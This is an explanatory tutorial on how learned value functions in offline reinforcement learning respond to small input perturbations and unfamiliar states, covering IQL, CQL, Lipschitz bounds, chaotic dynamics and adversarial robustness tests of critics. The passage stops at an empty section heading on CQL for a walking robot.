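# Sensitivity of learned value functions to small input changes and unfamiliar states in offline reinforcement learning

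## What is a learned value function, and when does its sign matter?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. An agent observes the *state* s of its surroundings, takes an *action* a, receives a number called the *reward* r and arrives in a next state s′. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the goal is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Usually the agent learns by trial and error. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the training algorithm instead receives a fixed dataset of transitions (s, a, r, s′), produced by an earlier *behaviour policy*, and collects no more data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as one example. A half-trained policy cannot be allowed to experiment on patients, but hospitals have records of the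 treatments that physicians chose and what followed.

To improve on the behaviour policy, the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the physician or the robot had acted differently. Most offline methods do this with a learned *value function*, a neural network that predicts future reward. Errors in its predictions carry over into the new policy before anyone has tested it.

### Values and advantages

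Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. The *state value* V(s) is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from state s under a given policy. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same expected sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The *advantage*, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is positive when a is better than the policy's average in that state. A network that estimates V or Q is called a *critic*.

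For example, a delivery robot at a junction can go left, straight or right, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left earns nothing immediately and 10 on the next step, when the task ends, so its action value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Going straight earns 6 and going right earns 2, and both end the task immediately. If the log contains the three actions equally often, the behaviour policy's state value at the junction is 17/3, or about 5.67.

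| Action | Q | Q minus the mean (5.67) | Q minus the 0.7 expectile (6.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | +3.33 | +2.31 |
| Straight | 6 | +0.33 | −0.69 |
| Right | 2 | −3.67 | −4.69 |

The last column is for implicit Q-learning, a training method described below. The advantages in the column before it add up to zero because advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities. When the available actions differ in value, some advantages are positive and others negative, and the advantage of a middling action, such as going straight, can be very close to zero.

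### How a critic trains

The junction is simple enough to work out by hand. In a long task nobody can add up all the future rewards for every action, and the usual way round this is the Bellman equation, which ties each value to the next one:

Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ · Q(s′,a′) ]

where a′ is the action that the policy takes in s′. Training turns the right-hand side into a target. For each logged transition the algorithm computes r + γ · Q(s′,a′) with the critic's current weights, or more often with an older copy of them called a target network, and adjusts Q(s,a) to reduce the squared difference. This is *bootstrapping*: the target for one value estimate contains another value estimate. When Q is a table with one entry per state and action, repeating the exact Bellman update leads to the true values. For neural networks that proof no longer holds, although Levine and colleagues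 note that large networks do tend to converge in practice.

Classic Q-learning uses the action with the highest predicted value in s′ as a′, while actor-critic methods sample a′ from the policy under training. In offline training, this causes a problem because a′ may not appear in the log for s′, in which case no observed reward has corrected the network's estimate of its value. Since the policy is trained to choose actions with high predicted values, it increasingly favours actions whose values are overestimated. An agent that could act in the environment would try these actions and use the resulting rewards to correct the estimates.

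Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, removed unseen actions from critic training altogether. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) fits V and Q side by side, on logged actions only:

- Loss for V: the average of |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², with u = Q(s,a) − V(s)
- Loss for Q: the average of ( r + γ · V(s′) − Q(s,a) )²

The term 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5 the first loss is ordinary squared error up to a constant factor, and V settles at the mean of the logged action values. A larger τ gives more weight to errors where V is below an action value than to errors where it is above, so V settles higher, at a statistic called the τ-expectile. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the log. Q has a separate, ordinary squared loss because an expectile over whole targets could make a bad action look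 good if it once led to a good state by chance.

The method is five years old and still in use. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes 0.7 as the typical τ and computes the advantage as the smaller of two Q-networks' outputs minus V. (Critics trained in parallel form an *ensemble*, which needs at least two.) For τ above 0.5 the expectile is higher than the average, so the paper is wrong to call it more conservative than a simple average. At the junction, using the expectile instead of the average raises V from 5.67 to 6.69 and lowers the advantage of going straight from +0.33 to −0.69, with no change to the robot or the rewards. A negative advantage in IQL therefore means that an action's value is below the expectile, but the action may still be better than the log's average.

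Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves unseen actions in the targets and pushes their values down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the squared Bellman error. One of their two main variants has this loss:

α · average over logged states of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over logged actions ] + ½ · average of ( r + γ · Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) )²

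The term with the logarithm is a soft version of the maximum over all actions. Minimising it lowers the critic's estimates for the actions it currently rates highest, while the subtracted term raises its estimates for actions in the dataset, and α sets the strength of both. Deliberately lowering estimates where data are scarce is called *pessimism*. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α their basic scheme gives, with high probability, a lower bound on the policy's value at each state in the dataset. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. Too much pessimism is also a problem, and researchers are still working on it. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) replaces the one-step target with one that uses several logged steps, partly to keep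 values from falling too low.

### Unfamiliar actions, unfamiliar states and small perturbations

An *out-of-distribution (OOD) action* is an action that the dataset does not contain at or near the given state. An *OOD state* is a state outside the region that the dataset covers. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines OOD actions only at states in the dataset, because every s and s′ in a Bellman target comes from the dataset. An overestimated value for an OOD action at one of these states can enter a target and spread to other estimates. OOD states never enter a target, so errors in their values do not affect training, and training does not correct them. Kumar and colleagues apply the CQL penalty only at states in the dataset, so its pessimism covers OOD actions at those states but gives no assurance about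 values at OOD states.

After deployment, the policy can reach states outside the region covered by the data. Mao and colleagues list three causes: the policy takes an OOD action that leads there, chance in the environment leads there despite familiar actions, or an outside force, such as wind or a person, pushes the agent there. One mistake can then lead to more. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with plain imitation, under the generous assumption that every logged state comes with the correct action. If the data are fixed, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes grows with the square of the task's length. If the learner can also get correct labels for the states it reaches by itself, the bound grows only in proportion to the length.

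A small perturbation of a familiar state is different from a wholly new state. A *perturbation of size ε* changes each coordinate of the input by at most ε, after all coordinates are scaled to comparable ranges. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models sensor noise, the clearest case, as a change in what the agent observes while the true state stays the same. The true value also stays the same, so any change in the critic's output is error. A gust of wind, however, moves the robot itself. If the robot is at the top of a staircase, moving a few centimetres may well justify a large drop in value, so a critic is not always wrong when its output changes sharply.

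Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make a related distinction. A change in how observations arise from states is a change in the process that generates the data, whereas a policy can reach regions that the log covers poorly even when the environment has not changed. They warn that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another. Experiments can easily blur this distinction. Mao and colleagues, for instance, produce their "OOD states" for training by adding Gaussian noise to logged states. With mild noise, these states remain close to familiar ones, so a method can handle them well and still fail in a room that the robot has never entered.

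### When zero means something

Suppose that every step of a task without end pays an extra b. Every V and every Q then rises by

b + γb + γ²b + … = b/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, a bonus of b = 0.01 added to every reward raises the value of every state by 1. A state worth −0.4 is then worth +0.6, but the best policy is the same. The advantage is also unchanged, because the constant is added to both Q and V and cancels. A constant error has the same effect as a bonus. If every Bellman target is too high by 0.01, the critic ends up too high by 1 everywhere, which doesn't affect how it ranks actions but can mislead anyone who interprets the sign of V.

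Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, give an example with three states in a loop from A to B to C and back, where the step from A to B has a reward of 3 and the others have a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9 the values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. Subtracting the average reward of 1 from the reward at every step changes them to 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04, so two of the three signs change but the order of the states stays the same. At γ = 0.99 the raw values are all close to 100 while the gaps between them are still about 1 or 2, so a critic with an error of one per cent can lose the gap between A and C. The practical reason for subtracting the average is that errors in a large common offset easily hide the small differences that matter for choosing actions.

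The cancellation holds only if the task never ends. When episodes can end, an action that prolongs the episode receives the per-step bonus or deduction more times. For example, if 4 is deducted from the robot's reward at each step, the value of going left at the junction falls from 9 to 1.4, because that takes two steps, while the value of going straight falls from 6 to 2, making it the best choice. The pessimism of CQL does not cancel either. In the tabular case, the more the penalised distribution's probability for an action exceeds the behaviour policy's, the more the penalty lowers that action's value. Because this amount differs between actions, CQL can, by design, change the sign of an advantage.

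The advantage is the clearest case in which the sign matters. It is positive for actions valued above the reference and negative for actions valued below it, and *policy extraction*, the step that turns a critic into a policy, can use the advantage to weight the logged actions. Subtracting one action value from another also cancels any offset they share, and the sign of the result shows which action is rated higher. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that choosing the higher-rated action is discontinuous, since a small change in Q can replace the chosen action with a completely different one.

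In a two-player game, the rules set the zero point of the value function. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which studies the self-taught program AlphaZero, scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the network's value estimates the expected result. A positive value means that a win is more likely than a loss. A value of zero can mean a certain draw or a position that either side is equally likely to win. The sign also depends on which player's perspective is used. The network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), a program for Chinese chess, evaluates positions for the side to move, so its output should change sign when the turn passes if the assessment of the game hasn't changed.

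Safety values have the most consequential zero. Here the designer supplies a function g(s), for instance the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required minimum, which is negative in failure states. The safety value tracks the worst g that lies ahead if the agent acts as safely as it can. Leaving out chance and outside disturbances, the discounted Bellman equation that Rao and colleagues start from is

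V(s) = (1−γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The safety Bellman equation takes a minimum where the ordinary Bellman equation takes a sum. States with V(s) ≥ 0 form the safe set, and states with V(s) < 0 are unsafe. Adding a constant to the safety margin g changes which states count as failures. A safety filter, which overrides a policy's action near the boundary of the safe set, relies directly on the sign of V.

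Even the exact solution of this equation can have the wrong sign when γ is less than 1, and Rao and colleagues give the safe-set interpretation for the limit where γ approaches 1. Suppose that g is 1 at every step until an unavoidable crash, and −0.5 from then on. A state k steps before the crash has the value 1 − 1.5 · γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is negative up to 40 steps before the crash and positive from 41, although the crash is unavoidable either way. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this problem by multiplying each future g by a positive discount, which cannot change its sign, before they take the minimum. They derive a Bellman equation whose exact solution is this minimum.

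Conventions also differ. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), uses a positive value to mean that the agent cannot avoid a violation, and a value of exactly zero for every safe state. Learned estimates for safe states will scatter around zero, so the user has to choose a tolerance above zero or else flag safe states at random.

When a decision depends on whether an estimate is above or below a threshold, the distance between the two is the *margin*. A *sign flip* occurs when the estimate minus the threshold changes sign. The *Lipschitz constant* of the estimate, L, is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. A perturbation of size ε within that region cannot cause a sign flip if the margin is larger than L · ε. At the junction, going left has a margin of 3.33 over the log's average and going straight has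 a margin of 0.33, so the estimate for going straight must have a Lipschitz constant one tenth as large to guarantee no flip under the same size of perturbation.

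## Why can a tiny change of input reverse the sign of an estimate?

A margin larger than L · ε rules out a sign flip, but a smaller margin may also be enough, because L is the steepest slope anywhere in a region and the estimate may be much flatter around a particular input. The sign can flip at that input only if a change of at most ε can move the estimate by more than the margin there.

### Margin and slope

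Let f(s) be an estimate minus its threshold, and suppose that it is positive. A perturbation δ flips the sign if it lowers f by more than f(s), so a flip is possible when the margin is smaller than the largest drop that any perturbation of size ε can cause. For a small ε the estimate is close to linear:

f(s + δ) ≈ f(s) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here gᵢ is the partial derivative of the estimate with respect to coordinate i, in other words its slope in that direction. The coordinates can move independently, so the largest drop comes from moving every one of them by the full ε against its slope. To first order, a flip is possible when

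f(s) < ε · ( |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ| )

Suppose that 17 numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, describe the state of a simulated robot. The estimate is 0.5, and its slope is 0.6 in every coordinate. The worst perturbation lowers every coordinate by ε, which lowers the estimate by 10.2ε because the slopes add up to 10.2. The sign therefore flips once ε exceeds 0.5/10.2, or about 0.049. Moving only one coordinate by 0.05 would change the estimate by just 0.03.

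Random errors are much less harmful here. If each coordinate moves up or down by 0.05 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √17, or about 0.12. The estimate is therefore about four standard deviations from zero. Moving 16 coordinates in the harmful direction and one in the other lowers the estimate by only 0.45, so the sign flips only if all 17 move in the harmful direction, which has a probability of 1 in 131,072. But if one coordinate had the whole slope of 10.2, half of these random perturbations would flip the sign, while the worst-case threshold would still be 0.049. A critic can therefore pass a test with random noise and fail against a deliberate search, and the gap is widest when many coordinates share the slope.

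A similar condition applies to a choice between two actions. Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, divide the gap between the best and second-best action values by 2L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of Q. The best action is certain to remain the best within this distance, which they call the influence radius. The factor of 2 is needed because one value can fall while the other rises. For the delivery robot at the junction, going left is worth 3 more than going straight, so with L = 10, going left remains the better choice within a radius of 0.15.

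### Small differences between large values

Advantages are as sensitive to small errors as the small gaps between states in the reward-centering example. With a reward of about 3 per step and γ = 0.99, a typical state value is about 300. If Q = 300.5 and V = 300, the advantage Q − V is +0.5. An error of 0.2% in either number is about 0.6, so underestimating Q or overestimating V by that much makes the advantage negative. Advantages this small are common because Q and V add up rewards over roughly a hundred steps, and a single action often affects only a small part of that sum.

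The slope of the advantage in each coordinate is the slope of Q minus the slope of V. Equal slopes cancel, but IQL has no term that makes the slopes of its separate networks match. Suppose V has a slope of 3 in each of the 17 coordinates and Q has a slope of 2.4. The difference is 0.6 per coordinate, as in the robot example, so the advantage again changes sign at ε of about 0.049. At that point V has changed by 2.5 and Q by 2.0, less than 1% of their size, so either critic would look steady when tested alone.

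### Why training leaves slopes unchecked

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) gives the critic losses for IQL and TD3+BC, an actor-critic method. Both losses compare predictions with targets at logged states and actions, and neither contains derivatives. Suppose that one coordinate, x, is a multiple of 0.1 in every logged state. Adding 0.5 · sin(10πx) to the critic leaves its predictions at those states, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but the added term has slopes of up to 15.7.

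The loss also does not constrain the critic's slope in directions in which the data never vary. If two joint angles are always equal in the log, a linear critic with slopes of 0.3 and 0.3 makes the same predictions on the logged data as one with slopes of 10.3 and −9.7. A sensor error that raises one reading by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05 has no effect on the first critic's output but changes the second's by 1. Training would not correct the second critic, because the two slopes always receive the same gradient and the difference between them stays at its random initial value. Real logs are rarely this extreme, but the joints of a walking robot do move together, and sensor errors can change one reading without changing the others in the same way.

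Dense data would determine the slopes if the targets were exact, but bootstrapped targets are estimates. If two logged states lie 0.01 apart and the critic's errors at their next states differ by 0.2, a critic that fits both targets has a slope error of about 20 between the two logged states.

These errors can also grow during training. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, model the growth with the expression

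γ · K(X′, X) − K(X, X)

where X stands for the logged state-action pairs, X′ for the pairs that appear in the targets, and K for how strongly an update at one set of inputs moves the outputs at another. The second term shrinks the errors. The first, which supervised learning lacks, can amplify them. In their runs of TD3+BC the critic loss converged on data from a simulated walker and exploded on human demonstrations of a task with a pen. The model is a linear approximation that treats K and the target actions as fixed late in training, and it describes the size of the errors rather than the slopes. Still, a critic whose outputs grow tenfold through larger weights in its last layer also has slopes ten times as steep.

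The architecture permits very steep slopes. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' own constants. When ε limits each coordinate separately, the constant of a weight matrix is its largest row sum of absolute weights. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and has a constant of 1. Three weight matrices, each with a largest row sum of 10, therefore allow a slope of up to 1,000. With that bound, the sign of an estimate with a margin of 0.5 is guaranteed only against perturbations smaller than 0.0005. The real slope is usually much lower. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, use the same product to certify policies that imitate an expert. They call the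 bound loose and warn that a policy with a large constant is not necessarily fragile.

ReLU units also make the critic piecewise linear, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. For a single input coordinate, a network with H layers of d units has at most (d + 1)^H linear pieces, according to *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019). Real networks probably have far fewer, according to research reviewed in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The first-order formula is exact within one piece but can fail completely across a kink. For example, the function 0.5 − 20 · max(0, x − 0.01) has a slope of zero at x = 0, so the formula predicts no flip at any ε, yet the function becomes negative beyond x = 0.035. Cho and colleagues, whose method compares a critic's slopes at two actions,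 similarly warn that for a general critic those slopes do not limit what happens between the two actions.

Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates adds further kinks. If one critic's estimate is 0.1 + 4x and the other's is 0.1 − 4x, their minimum peaks at x = 0 and falls on both sides. An error of 0.03 in x, in either direction, makes the minimum negative, whereas each critic's own estimate would change sign in only one direction.

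### When are the true values smooth?

A steep slope in the critic is an error only if the true values are flatter. To see when they are, take two nearby states and the same action in both. If the reward has a Lipschitz constant L_r, the immediate rewards differ by at most L_r times the distance between the states. Suppose that one step multiplies this distance by at most L_f. The rewards on the next step then differ by up to L_f times as much, and the discount multiplies this difference by γ. Adding up all the steps gives

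L_r · ( 1 + γL_f + (γL_f)² + … ) = L_r / (1 − γL_f)

The sum is finite only if γL_f < 1. Asadi and colleagues prove this bound for the optimal Q. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu and Yu, 2026) uses the same condition for offline training with a learned model of the environment.

The value of a given policy may also differ between the two states because the policy may choose different actions in them. Rachelson and Lagoudakis therefore replace L_f with L_p · (1 + L_π), where L_p measures how strongly the next state depends on the current state and action, and L_π measures how quickly the policy's action changes from state to state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) uses separate constants for the state and the action, so abrupt changes in the policy's action raise the bound less where actions have little influence.

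The condition is strict at common discount factors. With γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1, the bound on the slope is about 9 if L_f = 0.9, but 100 if L_f = 1 and about 200 if L_f = 1.005. Once L_f reaches about 1.01, the formula gives no bound. A value function can therefore satisfy the condition and still be steep. With a slope of 100, moving the state by just over 0.005 reverses a margin of 0.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Rachelson and Lagoudakis point out that a task that violates it may still have smooth values.

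### Cliffs, contacts and chaos

In many tasks the reward jumps at the edge of a goal region. In *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces*, Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) analyse a swimmer who moves along a line against a current and earns a large reward for reaching the far end. The optimal value is that reward times γ^k, where k is the number of steps still needed, so it drops abruptly at every position where one more step becomes necessary. With a reward of 100 and γ = 0.99, the drop nearest the goal is about 1, twice the advantage of 0.5 in the earlier example. When Gottesman and colleagues added a little random noise to the movement, the jumps became slopes that were still much steeper than the overall trend.

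They also limit the size of the jumps. If rewards are never negative and the agent can always get from the worse of two neighbouring states to the better one in k steps, their optimal values differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ^k of the highest value. At γ = 0.99, this is 1% for a single step and about 40% for two points on opposite sides of a maze wall with a 50-step detour between them. If the agent cannot get back, as at a cliff, the difference can be as large as the highest value itself.

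Contacts can have similar effects, since a robot's foot that catches on a step and one that just clears it may have started from almost the same state. But true values can be steep even when the rewards and the motion are smooth. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) gives an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step raises the state to the power 1.5, and the reward equals the state. A state of exactly 1 never changes, like a perfectly balanced pole, while every lower state moves towards 0. With γ = 0.99, the value of state 1 is 100, and the value of state 0.99 works out at about 9.9.

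Harder and Peitz place the boundary at L_f = 1/γ. Below it the true value function is certain to have a finite Lipschitz constant, provided that the reward has one. Above it they can guarantee only a weaker property, Hölder continuity, which limits the difference in value to a constant times distance^β, with

β = ln(1/γ) / ln L_f

The logistic map, which sends x to 4x(1 − x), is a standard example of chaos and has L_f = 4. At γ = 0.8 this gives β = 0.16, so making a perturbation a thousand times smaller reduces the bound only about threefold. When the reward equals x, the value function has no derivative at any point, so a critic has no true slope to learn. If a system has smooth rewards, adding Gaussian noise at every step makes its value function differentiable. Real machines always have some noise, so their value functions may be steep but still differentiable.

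Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) reach the same threshold in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* using the Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. A finite slope is no longer guaranteed when λ is greater than −ln γ. At γ = 0.99, this happens if the distance between trajectories grows by slightly more than 1% per step. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments, which is a slightly weaker condition than λ > −ln γ.

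Experiments by Wang and colleagues support the theory indirectly. They changed a policy's parameters in tiny steps and measured its total cost from a fixed starting state. For an inverted pendulum, the cost changed smoothly. For an acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated an exponent of 0.43 at γ = 0.9, where a smooth function would have 1, and the cost became rougher as γ rose. A hopping robot behaved like the acrobot. They did not vary the state, so roughness across states is an inference from the theorem. The theorem also assumes that the task never ends and that motion has no jumps, which excludes hard contacts. With a fixed number of steps and smooth dynamics, the objective is smooth but can still be extremely steep. If distances double at every step and γ = 0.99, a reward with a slope of 1 ten steps ahead contributes a slope of 0.99¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about 926.

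Dong and colleagues built a task in which the best action itself changes over tiny distances. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and each step shifts its digits one place to the left. The reward is 1 if the first digit is 1, and otherwise 0. One of the two actions also adds a very small amount to the state, which changes a digit that will reach the front after about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps, but this action slightly reduces the reward. The best action depends on digit H + 1 of the current state, so it alternates across 2^(H+1) equal intervals. At γ = 0.9 there are 2,048 intervals, and moving the state by 0.0005 can reverse which action is truly better. Dong and colleagues prove that the number of pieces a piecewise-linear policy needs to earn at least 92% of the best possible reward grows exponentially with H. The construction is artificial, but they also found complicated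 action values in a fair share of randomly generated tasks with simple dynamics. They hypothesize that real tasks are similar.

Some sign flips are therefore correct, as at the top of a staircase. But if the robot is standing safely near the edge and a faulty sensor reading puts it past the edge, even a perfect critic returns the wrong sign for the robot's real position. Smoothing the critic could prevent this error, but only by making the critic less accurate when the robot really has gone over the edge.

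### Critics can also be too smooth

Neural networks learn broad trends before fine detail, a tendency called spectral bias. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, tested its effect on critics in a small task adapted from Dong and colleagues. The state was a number between 0 and 1, the reward equalled the state, and each of two actions moved the state by a random piecewise-linear rule with ten kinks. A four-layer network trained by bootstrapping for 400 epochs (passes through the data) missed much of the detail in the optimal Q-function.

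The same network also underfitted when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A 12-layer network did no better. The original four-layer network fitted well after 2,000 epochs, so it was large enough but had needed more training.

In the theory of very wide networks, the error in each component of the function shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The rate λ (not the Lyapunov exponent) is lower for finer detail. If λ is ten times lower for the fine detail than for the broad trend, 63% of the fine error remains when the broad error has fallen to 1%. Yang and colleagues also found that the true values contain more fine detail as the horizon or γ grows, so long-term tasks are the hardest to fit.

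The paper's remedy first passes the input through a layer of adjustable sine waves. With this layer, the network fitted the toy values in 400 epochs, but a large constant offset remained until the target network was removed. Such an offset can reverse the sign of V, as adding a bonus to every reward can.

Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to the small number of updates that online training allows between rounds of data collection. Offline training can keep updating on the same data, and Cho and colleagues train for a million steps, so undertraining may be less of a problem there. Yang and colleagues' toy task has only one state coordinate, so it can't show how many steps a robot with 17 coordinates would need.

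The same critic can be too smooth where the true value drops sharply and too steep in a direction in which the logged data never varied. Oversmoothing also produces wrong signs. Suppose the true value drops from +5 to −0.2 at an edge, and the critic replaces the drop with a straight slope from 0.05 before the edge to 0.05 after it. Its estimate stays positive until 0.046 past the edge. If the true value instead drops from +0.2 to −5, the estimate falls below zero 0.046 before the edge, where the robot is still safe.

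## How sensitive are trained critics when they are tested?

A formula can give the condition under which a sign can flip, but not how often trained networks meet it. Researchers usually test sensitivity by giving an agent slightly wrong observations and measuring how much reward it loses, but the critic may not be the cause of that loss. When people apply CQL, IQL or TD3+BC to robots, a separate policy network, the *actor*, chooses the actions after training, and the critic no longer has to run. The actor can therefore fail even when the critic's estimates stay steady, and large swings in those estimates need not reduce the reward.

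### How the tests work

In these tests the agent chooses its action based on ŝ, usually the true state s plus a perturbation of size ε, while the simulator continues from s.

The simplest test adds random noise, but the type of noise varies between papers. *RORL* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a method for training steadier agents offline, draws each coordinate's error uniformly from between −ε and ε. *Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) uses normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of ε. About a third of the normally distributed errors exceed ε in magnitude, and their standard deviation is 1.7 times that of the uniform errors, so results at the same ε are not directly comparable.

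A gradient search can test the critic itself by looking for the ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). It starts at or near s, computes the slope of V in each coordinate and moves that coordinate a small step in the direction that lowers V. If a coordinate leaves the permitted range, the search moves it back to the edge. After a fixed number of steps, the difference between V(s) and V(ŝ) shows how far the search lowered the estimate. If the estimate is negative, the search raises V instead.

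V(ŝ) is a poor target for someone who wants to reduce the agent's reward, because it estimates the reward available from ŝ and the robot is really at s. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* therefore recommends minimising

Q(s, π(ŝ))

where π(ŝ) is the action that the policy takes when it observes ŝ. This is the estimated value, in the true state, of an action chosen on false information. The critic never receives ŝ in this search, so the result says nothing about how its estimate changes with the observation. The search direction depends on the critic's slope in the action and the policy's slope in the state. An earlier version of the attack followed the gradient of Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which also includes the critic's slope in the state, and the paper found the corrected version more successful.

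The search for the largest policy change maximises a measure of the difference between the policy's action probabilities at s and at ŝ, without using a critic. This measure is zero at ŝ = s and cannot be negative, so its slope there is also zero, and the search needs some randomness to get started.

The same 2020 paper gives a theoretical reason for this test. The worst perturbation lowers the policy's true value by at most

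2 · [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · R · D

where R is the largest absolute reward and D is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99 the bound is about 19,800 · R · D. Two policies' values can never differ by more than 200 · R, however, so the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01. It supports the idea that a very steady policy loses little reward, but it is far too loose to predict the loss of a typical one.

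### Measuring sign flips

None of these tests directly shows how often a small perturbation reverses the sign of an estimate, but two measures would. As before, f(s) is an estimate minus its threshold. The *smallest flipping radius* of an input, ρ(s), is the smallest ε at which some perturbation reverses the sign of f. The *flip share* F(ε) is the share of test inputs for which ρ(s) is at most ε. If four states have radii of 0.01, 0.03, 0.08 and 0.4, then F(0.05) is 50%.

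The average change in a critic's output ignores the margins, so it cannot replace either measure. Both measures also need a meaningful threshold, which a raw V often lacks.

A gradient search can only establish that a flip exists. If it finds one at ε = 0.04, ρ(s) is at most 0.04, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. A *certificate* instead calculates a limit on how far the output can move under any permitted perturbation. If that limit is smaller than the margin, no flip is possible. *Convex relaxation* can produce such a limit by replacing the bent graph of each ReLU unit with a simpler region that contains it. The resulting limit is always valid but may be much too high. A successful search therefore gives an upper bound on ρ(s), and a certificate gives a lower bound.

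The closest published figure in these studies is the *action certification rate* in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It applies to deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn online and always take the action with the highest predicted value. For a network that chooses action a* in state s, the certificate gives an upper bound on Q(ŝ,a) − Q(ŝ,a*) for every other action a, over all permitted perturbed states ŝ. If no bound is above zero, no permitted perturbation can change the chosen action. The rate is the share of an agent's decisions that pass this test, so 100% minus the rate is an upper bound on the share that a permitted perturbation could change.

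For ordinary DQN agents in the Atari games Pong, Freeway and BankHeist, the rate was 0%. The perturbation could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of the brightness range, a single step on the usual scale. A gradient search within this limit reduced the score in Pong from 21 to −21, the best and worst possible results. The score fell from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. DQN has no separate actor, so the lost reward must come from changes in the order of the predicted action values. These games are therefore much better evidence about critics than most tests on robots. But the agents learned online, and their inputs were images, where a perturbation can spread its effect over thousands of pixels.

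The certification rate can be misleading on its own. In Pong, an agent trained to resist gradient searches had a certification rate of 0% even though it kept its perfect score of 21 under attack. Another agent, trained with convex relaxation, also scored 21 but had a rate of 100%. A rate of 0% can therefore mean that the certificate is too loose, and an unchanged score does not guarantee that every decision is safe.

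Yang et al. and Nguyen et al. tested offline agents but did not report flip shares or flipping radii. A researcher could measure these without a simulator. For IQL, they could take logged states and actions, give Q and V the same perturbed state ŝ, and search for the smallest perturbation that changes the sign of Q(ŝ,a) − V(ŝ).

### A lower value need not mean a worse action

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* also contains a test that separates the critic's output from the agent's reward. The test used agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another online method, which learns V but not Q. These agents had separate actor and critic networks, and the critic-based attack looked for the ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ).

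The attack hardly affected two of the three simulated robots. The average reward of a two-legged walker fell from 4,620 to 4,589, and that of a humanoid rose from 5,271 to 5,495, which is well within the variation between episodes. The reward of the third robot, a one-legged hopper, fell from 3,168 to 1,799. But all three policies had serious weaknesses, because a stronger attack within the same limits on ε reduced the walker's reward to 914, the humanoid's to 1,036 and the hopper's to 779.

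An observation can lower the critic's value estimate, V, while the actor still chooses a suitable action. If someone used that critic to stop the robot whenever V fell below a threshold, the same observation might trigger a false alarm. The reward in the original test would not show this risk, because no decision in that test depended on V.

### CQL on a walking robot

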